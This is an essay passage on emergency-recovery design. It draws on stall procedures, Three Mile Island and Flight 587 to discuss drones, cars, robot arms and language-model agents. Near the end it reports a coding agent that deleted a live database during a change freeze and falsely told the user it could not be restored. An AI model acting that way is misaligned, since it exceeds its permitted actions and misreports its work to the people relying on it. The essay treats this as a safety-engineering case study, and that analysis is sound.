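A better approach is to make a needless fallback less harmful. The vehicle can slow down first and check the alarm against a second kind of sensor. If doubt remains and the vehicle can still drive, it can look for a place out of traffic before stopping. After a suspected collision with a person, it should stay still, even if someone might have faked the signs. If it loses its connection but its own sensors work, it can finish the trip or park, as the Chinese draft implies, so that an attacker gains little by jamming the network.

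Commands to a whole fleet need the most protection. In California, an official can use an off-limits order to move every car out of an area within minutes, and someone with a forged order could do the same. A company therefore has to verify who sent an order before acting on it, and still meet the two-minute deadline.

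## How far procedures from other fields carry over to software

Designers of recovery controllers often start from procedures written for pilots and plant operators, who have decades of experience with emergencies. Before copying a step, a designer should ask why it is there. Some steps follow from the physics of the system, which is the same whoever controls it. Others make up for human limits that a program may not have, such as startle, narrow attention and poor recall under stress.

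Flight procedures for stalls and upsets contain both kinds of step:

| Part of the procedure | What it corrects for | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Push the nose down before levelling the wings | Roll controls work badly on a stalled wing | Yes, for the same type of aircraft |
| Disconnect the autopilot first | Two controllers working against each other | Yes, as a rule that one controller at a time commands the actuators |
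| Avoid large, repeated rudder movements | The limited strength of the tail | Yes |
| Keep the list short enough to memorise | Weak recall under stress | Not for that reason, though a short list is easier to test |
| Have the second pilot call out divergences | The first pilot's narrowed attention | Partly, as an independent monitor |

### How pilots perform when surprised

Simulator studies give some idea of how much human limits matter. In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies they had practised in training. The pilots responded well when an emergency arose as it had in training, but when it came unexpectedly, they took longer to respond and their responses varied much more.

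Landman, Groen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, first practised eight recoveries in a simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. To make the unwarned stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilot that the next part of the session was about spatial disorientation, then triggered the stall while he was looking away to rate his motion sickness.

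| What the pilot did | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough, and avoided a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The pilots' average response time rose from 2.0 seconds in the expected stall to 4.1 seconds in the surprise stall, partly because they had been looking away. Their average altitude loss rose from about 1,500 feet to about 1,700. Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when surprised, and none met more.

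*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, an FAA-led study by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, found similar problems in a larger group. The researchers briefed 45 airline pilots on the stall template, then had them fly an approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport in a Boeing 737 simulator. At 2,100 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Only ten pilots followed the whole template, and only 19 kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. About half tried to control the roll too early or too strongly. In one version of the simulator, the aircraft barely rolled on its own in a stall, but one pilot still reached a bank of nearly 60 degrees, almost entirely through his own inputs.

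The two later studies show that experienced people often fail to carry out an order they have just been taught. They don't prove that the exact order is essential, because all 65 pilots recovered. But departing from it can increase the altitude lost. One pilot in the FAA study started about 1,950 feet above the ground, raised the nose and applied full thrust, and lost 1,700 feet while reaching 73 degrees of bank. Another, who followed the template, lost 610 feet. Schroeder and colleagues chose these two as extremes, so the typical difference is smaller.

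A program that has correctly identified a stall will carry out the steps in order every time. This avoids the main problem in these studies, poor adherence to the procedure, but identifying the stall is still a problem.

### Startle and surprise

Landman and colleagues distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what the instruments show, and resolving that mismatch takes mental effort.

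Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six pilots flew eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall alarm. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd ones and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported a stronger startle responded more slowly, but there was no significant link with surprise. Surprise could still affect flying, because the number task measures only a pilot's spare attention.

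Software has no startle reflex, so a program doesn't need a step meant to calm the operator. Surprise does have a counterpart in software, because a program can also carry a wrong assumption into a new situation. One of Landman's pilots said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". A position estimator that still relies on a failed camera has a comparable fault, as does a policy whose memory contains a plan for an object that has since moved. A recovery controller should therefore recheck assumptions and plans kept from before the alarm, a step that a stall template written for people doesn't mention.

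### Acting before diagnosing

Since surprised people diagnose badly, some procedures put action first. An EU-funded project called Man4Gen, which involved Boeing and Airbus, studied how airline crews handle unexpected events. Its *Final report of research methods* (2015) describes great variation in how crews understood the events, set priorities and acted. According to Flying, an aviation magazine, the project recommends the following order:

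1. Stabilise the flight path.
2. Deal with immediate threats.
3. Make a short-term plan that buys time.
4. Identify the situation.
5. Take appropriate actions and check their effects.
6. Make a long-term plan.

Identifying the situation is the fourth step. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a shorter drill based on the same idea. The crew brings the nose to the horizon, sets the power to 80 per cent and levels the wings before analysing what is wrong.

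This order suits software too, because a program often needs time to collect evidence, even though it doesn't need time to calm down. For example, a thrown quadrotor has to stop tumbling before it can use its camera to work out its position.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry has the most developed version of this approach. On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, causing one of its reactors to shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

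The operators had event-based procedures, which required them to identify the accident before they could find the instructions for it. They saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and concluded that the circuit held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. In fact, the core was losing water, and about half of the core melted.

US regulators then required plants to adopt symptom-based procedures. In the version developed for Westinghouse reactors, operators monitor six safety functions, in this order:

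1. Keep the chain reaction shut down.
2. Keep the core cool.
3. Keep a way to carry heat out of the cooling circuit.
4. Protect the reactor vessel from cracking.
5. Protect the containment building.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling circuit.

A short decision tree for each function turns instrument readings into a colour. Red means an extreme threat to the function, orange a severe threat, yellow that the function is not fully satisfied, and green that it is. Operators respond to any red before any orange, and take functions of the same colour in list order. They therefore respond to a red on containment before an orange on core cooling, which is higher on the list. A strictly lexicographic controller would deal with core cooling first, however slight the problem.

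At Three Mile Island, such a tree would have pointed to the high temperature at the top of the core. The operators could then have restored cooling without knowing about the valve.

Symptom-based procedures work only if they rely on the right symptoms. The water level in the pressuriser was also a symptom, but it misled the operators because it didn't show whether water covered the core. A designer should choose readings that measure the function that matters as directly as possible. For a robot carrying a cup, that might be the force on the fingers rather than the command to close the gripper, which shows only what the robot tried to do.

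Plants also kept procedures for particular accidents. If operators identify a burst tube in a steam generator, for instance, they follow the procedure for it while continuing to check the six functions. A serious threat to any of those functions interrupts the specific procedure. Software can use the same arrangement, with a specialised response for failures it recognises and a general rule that can override that response.

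### Short rules and long lists

Two FAA-sponsored reports question how much written procedures can cover. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for if-then checklists to cover, so crews will face some new events and have to improvise.

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) studied 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They concluded that pilots recognise when to depart from a checklist and can develop new solutions by trial and error. But they chose these accidents because the crews had succeeded, so the sample can't show how often improvising makes things worse.

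A symptom-based rule doesn't need a list of every state. If each of the six nuclear safety functions can have any of four colours, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, but operators need at most 18 responses, one for each function in each colour other than green, and a rule for which to do first. This approach also covers causes that nobody has thought of, as long as they show up in the readings and the response still works.

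The reply is weakest on that last condition. In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots couldn't move the control surfaces. "Control the aircraft first" was still the right priority, but the crew had no procedure for doing it. They found they could steer roughly by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

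Engineers have programmed software to use a pilots' technique, controlling a plane with engine thrust alone. NASA built such a system and used it to land an F-15 fighter in 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in 1995. A controller can therefore use an unusual actuator well, but only if its designers have included that actuator in its model.

Hancock and colleagues' argument applies mainly after the first seconds of a recovery, when the system is stable but damaged, or has to finish a task in a situation nobody planned for.

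### American Airlines Flight 587

People can also learn the wrong response from a procedure. On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300 took off from New York and flew into turbulence left by a Boeing 747. The co-pilot pushed the rudder pedals almost fully one way and then the other several times, and the tail fin broke off within about seven seconds. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

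The rudder reversals put the aircraft in danger, which the turbulence alone had not done. Full rudder swings the nose to one side, so the air meets the fin at an angle and pushes against the rudder's force. If the pilot then reverses the rudder, its force acts in the same direction as that push. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the load on the fin reached about twice the largest load that designers expect in service, and that the fin had met its certification requirements.

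The NTSB named the sensitivity of the A300's rudder and the airline's upset training as contributing factors. At that speed, about 3 centimetres of pedal movement gave full rudder. In one of the airline's simulator exercises, turbulence from another aircraft rolled the airliner steeply while the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls. The NTSB thought this could have given the co-pilot an exaggerated idea of such turbulence and encouraged him to respond aggressively. Airbus put more of the blame on the training, and American Airlines put more on the rudder.

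In Flight Safety Foundation's *Not Worth Being Upset* (2011), Alaska Airlines captain Bryan Burks reports similar faults in some simulators, which let pilots recover faster by using extremely aggressive control movements that would have damaged a real aircraft. He says simulators could also stop responding to a pilot's inputs during a reset without the pilot knowing. Burks adds that the simulators' accuracy in normal manoeuvres had led airlines to overestimate their realism outside the tested envelope.

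A reinforcement learning algorithm trained in such a simulator and rewarded for fast recovery would probably learn the aggressive response more thoroughly than a person would. The simulator therefore needs to model structural loads, or at least end a run when the policy reverses a control too quickly. An independent limit in the aircraft gives further protection if the simulator is wrong.

### Five conditions for transfer

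The one-dimensional system used throughout shows what a simple recovery rule needs. Let

x' = x + b·u,

where the push u is still limited to 1, and b is again the control effectiveness, which is 1 for a healthy actuator and negative if the controls act in reverse. The rule is to push toward zero at full strength until |x| falls to 0.4, then return control to the learned policy.

For positive x, a full push gives x' = x − b, so x shrinks only if b is larger than x. If the system first drifts for d seconds with no push, x grows to x·e^d. The rule can therefore succeed only if

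x·e^d < b.

At x = 0.6 with a healthy actuator, the push has to begin within ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 seconds. If the actuator has lost 30 per cent of its strength, the limit falls to 0.15 seconds. If it has lost half, even an immediate push fails.

The damage also changes when the recovery should hand control back to the learned policy. The policy never pushes harder than 0.5, and after a 30 per cent loss that push has the effect of only 0.35. The policy can then hold the system only below 0.35, so handing control back at 0.4 would fail.

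The rule thus depends on five conditions:

1. The direction of recovery is known, which here means the sign of b.
2. The symptoms are observable. The controller has to measure x, but it doesn't need to know what disturbed the system.
3. The actuators still work well enough.
4. There is enough time.
5. The rule ends in a state worth returning to.

In a real emergency, the direction of recovery can be unclear when two rules conflict. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how a crew that stalls near the ground may hear a terrain warning to pull up when they need to push the nose down to recover from the stall. An instructor warns, "Pulling up kills you." The crew can respond to the terrain only after the wings are producing lift again, so the stall rule has to come first.

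The instruments that show symptoms can fail during an emergency. Air France 447 lost reliable airspeed readings. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami cut the power to many instruments, and workers used car batteries to restart some of them. One gauge then showed far more water in a reactor than there was. A program needs a way to mark a reading as unknown and a response that doesn't rely on that reading.

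United 232 did not meet the third condition because the control surfaces that every procedure relied on had stopped working. If it has time, a controller can test this condition by making a small movement and checking the response.

Software's clearest advantage is speed. The surprised pilots in Landman's study took 4.1 seconds to respond, about eight times as long as the one-dimensional system allows at x = 0.6. A procedure that a person is too slow to carry out may therefore be practical for a program. But the advantage shrinks if the monitor waits for several alarms or queries a large model.

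The last condition is easy to overlook because a state can look safe without being stable. Immediately after shutdown, a nuclear reactor still produces about 6 per cent of its full-power heat, which at Three Mile Island was roughly 160 megawatts. Recovery therefore requires both shutting the reactor down and keeping it cooled.

### A drone, a car and a robot arm

The conditions give different results for different machines. The table includes a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a computer by issuing commands or clicking on the screen.

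| Condition | Small drone | Car in a skid | Robot arm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known direction | Toward upright | Yes, once it is clear which end is sliding | Depends on the object | Rarely |
| Observable symptoms | Rotation and tilt | Rotation compared with steering | Partly, from cameras | Error messages, but many mistakes cause none |
| Working actuators | Usually, unless a rotor fails | Brakes and steering, limited by grip | Usually | Depends on permissions and backups |
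| Enough time | Depends on height | Often less than a second | Usually plenty | Often plenty, but some actions take effect at once |
| State worth returning to | Level hover | Following the road | Depends on the task | A saved earlier state, if there is one |

A drone is close to ideal for a fixed procedure, because the first goal is almost always to stop rotating and point the thrust upward. The main exception is a failed rotor, which requires a different way of flying. The drone's onboard computer can respond within hundredths of a second. If a drone with its rotors stopped had to wait 4.1 seconds for a surprised person to act, it would fall about 80 metres, ignoring air resistance.

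For a car in a skid, the transfer has already happened. Electronic stability control, which has been compulsory on new cars in the United States since the 2012 model year, compares how fast the car is turning with how fast the driver is trying to turn. At low sideways force, the intended turning rate is approximately

r = v × δ / L,

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. At 20 metres per second, with the wheels turned by 2 degrees and axles 2.7 metres apart, r is about 15 degrees per second. If the car is turning at 25, the rear is probably sliding, and the system brakes the outside front wheel to slow the rotation. If it is turning at 8, the front is probably sliding, and the system brakes the inside rear wheel.

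Electronic stability control corrects a skid by braking individual wheels, which a driver can't do. It has the same goal as steering into a skid and relies on the same physics, but its engineers didn't have to copy the driver's movements. US insurance researchers estimate that it roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash.

Stability control works because the driver's steering is usually a good target for the car to follow. It doesn't help a driverless car choose where to stop after a collision, which was the problem in the Cruise case.

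A robot arm can "stabilise first" in a fraction of a second by holding still. Getting back to a good state is harder, because no fixed direction leads there. Stabilising first, as in the Man4Gen order, still keeps the arm from doing further damage while a slower model is used to diagnose the problem. However, it doesn't provide the skill needed to repair the mistake, and the policies in RoboRecover's tests often lacked that skill.

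### Pausing a software agent

A language-model agent that tidies a company's files, changes code or books flights has no standard recovery move like lowering the nose of a stalled aircraft, because the right correction depends on the mistake. Many mistakes also produce no alarm. If the agent edits the wrong customer's record, the database accepts the change just as it would a correct one.

Pausing is usually the easiest part of recovery in software. Unlike an aircraft, a document stays as it is while the agent waits, so the agent can stop making changes and use only commands that read information. But pausing is not always safe. If the agent has copied half of a database to a new server, customers may be using both versions. A scheduled job that the agent started may also keep running. The equivalent of stabilising the aircraft is therefore to stop every process that the agent started and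 that is still making changes, then inspect the result.

An agent can also quit a task rather than pause it. In 2025, Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested 12 language models on tasks in which careless use of software tools could cause harm. Another language model simulated the tools, so the agents could do no real damage. When the researchers explicitly told the agents to quit if a task seemed too risky, their safety scores rose by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03. These results are encouraging, but a language model also did the scoring, and newer agents may respond differently. An agent that quits halfway through a real task may also leave problems that the simulation didn't count.

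### Undoing an action

Undoing a change is a software agent's closest equivalent to an actuator that always pushes in the right direction. If the agent saves the state before making a change, it can restore that state without knowing why the change failed.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM described STRATUS, an agent that uses this method to repair faults in cloud computing systems. After making a set of changes, STRATUS checks the system's health. If the system is worse, it undoes the changes and tries something else. On two benchmarks, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undoing changes, because STRATUS differs from the other agents in several ways.

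An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. It told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it himself with the normal rollback function. Operators should therefore test the backup system to find out which actions can be undone, rather than rely on the agent's account.

Restoring an old state can itself do damage. Suppose an online shop receives 40 orders a minute, and the agent restores a copy of the database from half an hour earlier. The shop loses 1,200 orders unless it has a separate record of them. A snapshot is worth restoring only if nothing important has happened since it was taken, or if someone can replay the changes made after it.

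Plaut distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. An agent can't reverse an order for the wrong part, for example, but the company can return it and pay for the postage. Other actions are beyond repair:

- A private document can't become secret again after a stranger has read it.
- A cryptocurrency payment to a thief is normally gone for good.
- Data can't be restored if the agent deleted the only copy, or deleted the backups too.
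- A command that moves a machine or changes a patient's medicine may hurt someone before anyone can cancel it.

Irreversible actions are rare, but a long task is more likely to include one. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that about 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending email.

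### Asking for help

An agent that can't undo an action can ask a person before taking it, but knowing when to ask is difficult. In Plaut's CoinRun experiments, which Czempin and colleagues extended in 2026, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. One of the two best methods ignored the game and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1 per cent, the agent has a 39 per cent chance of asking within 50 steps and a 95 per cent chance within 300. It therefore asks mostly on levels that are taking too long, which are often those where it is pursuing the wrong goal.

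A time limit would also stop a computer agent that keeps trying to fix the same error. But as Plaut points out, the method works in CoinRun only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm there. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in its second action does the damage long before the time limit.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers measured how much a user's help improved the results of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shares its plans with the user. On a set of difficult research questions, it answered 30 per cent correctly by itself and 52 per cent with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. It asked for help in about 10 per cent of the tasks, but relied on the user for the final answer in about 18 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from the user's extra information, and a real supervisor may know less.

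People also stop reading questions that come too often. Anthropic's data from its coding agent suggest that new users let it act without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble works for code with a saved history, where a late interruption does little harm, but not for an email that has already been sent.

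A better trigger for asking the user is the kind of action the agent is about to take. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that asks before each of them interrupts its user about once in 125 actions, and it doesn't have to recognise that it is confused. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly, which is difficult because saving a file can be harmless in one folder and publish a website in another. The software that enforces the rule should also be separate from the agent. For example, it could withhold the payment password from the agent until a person approves.
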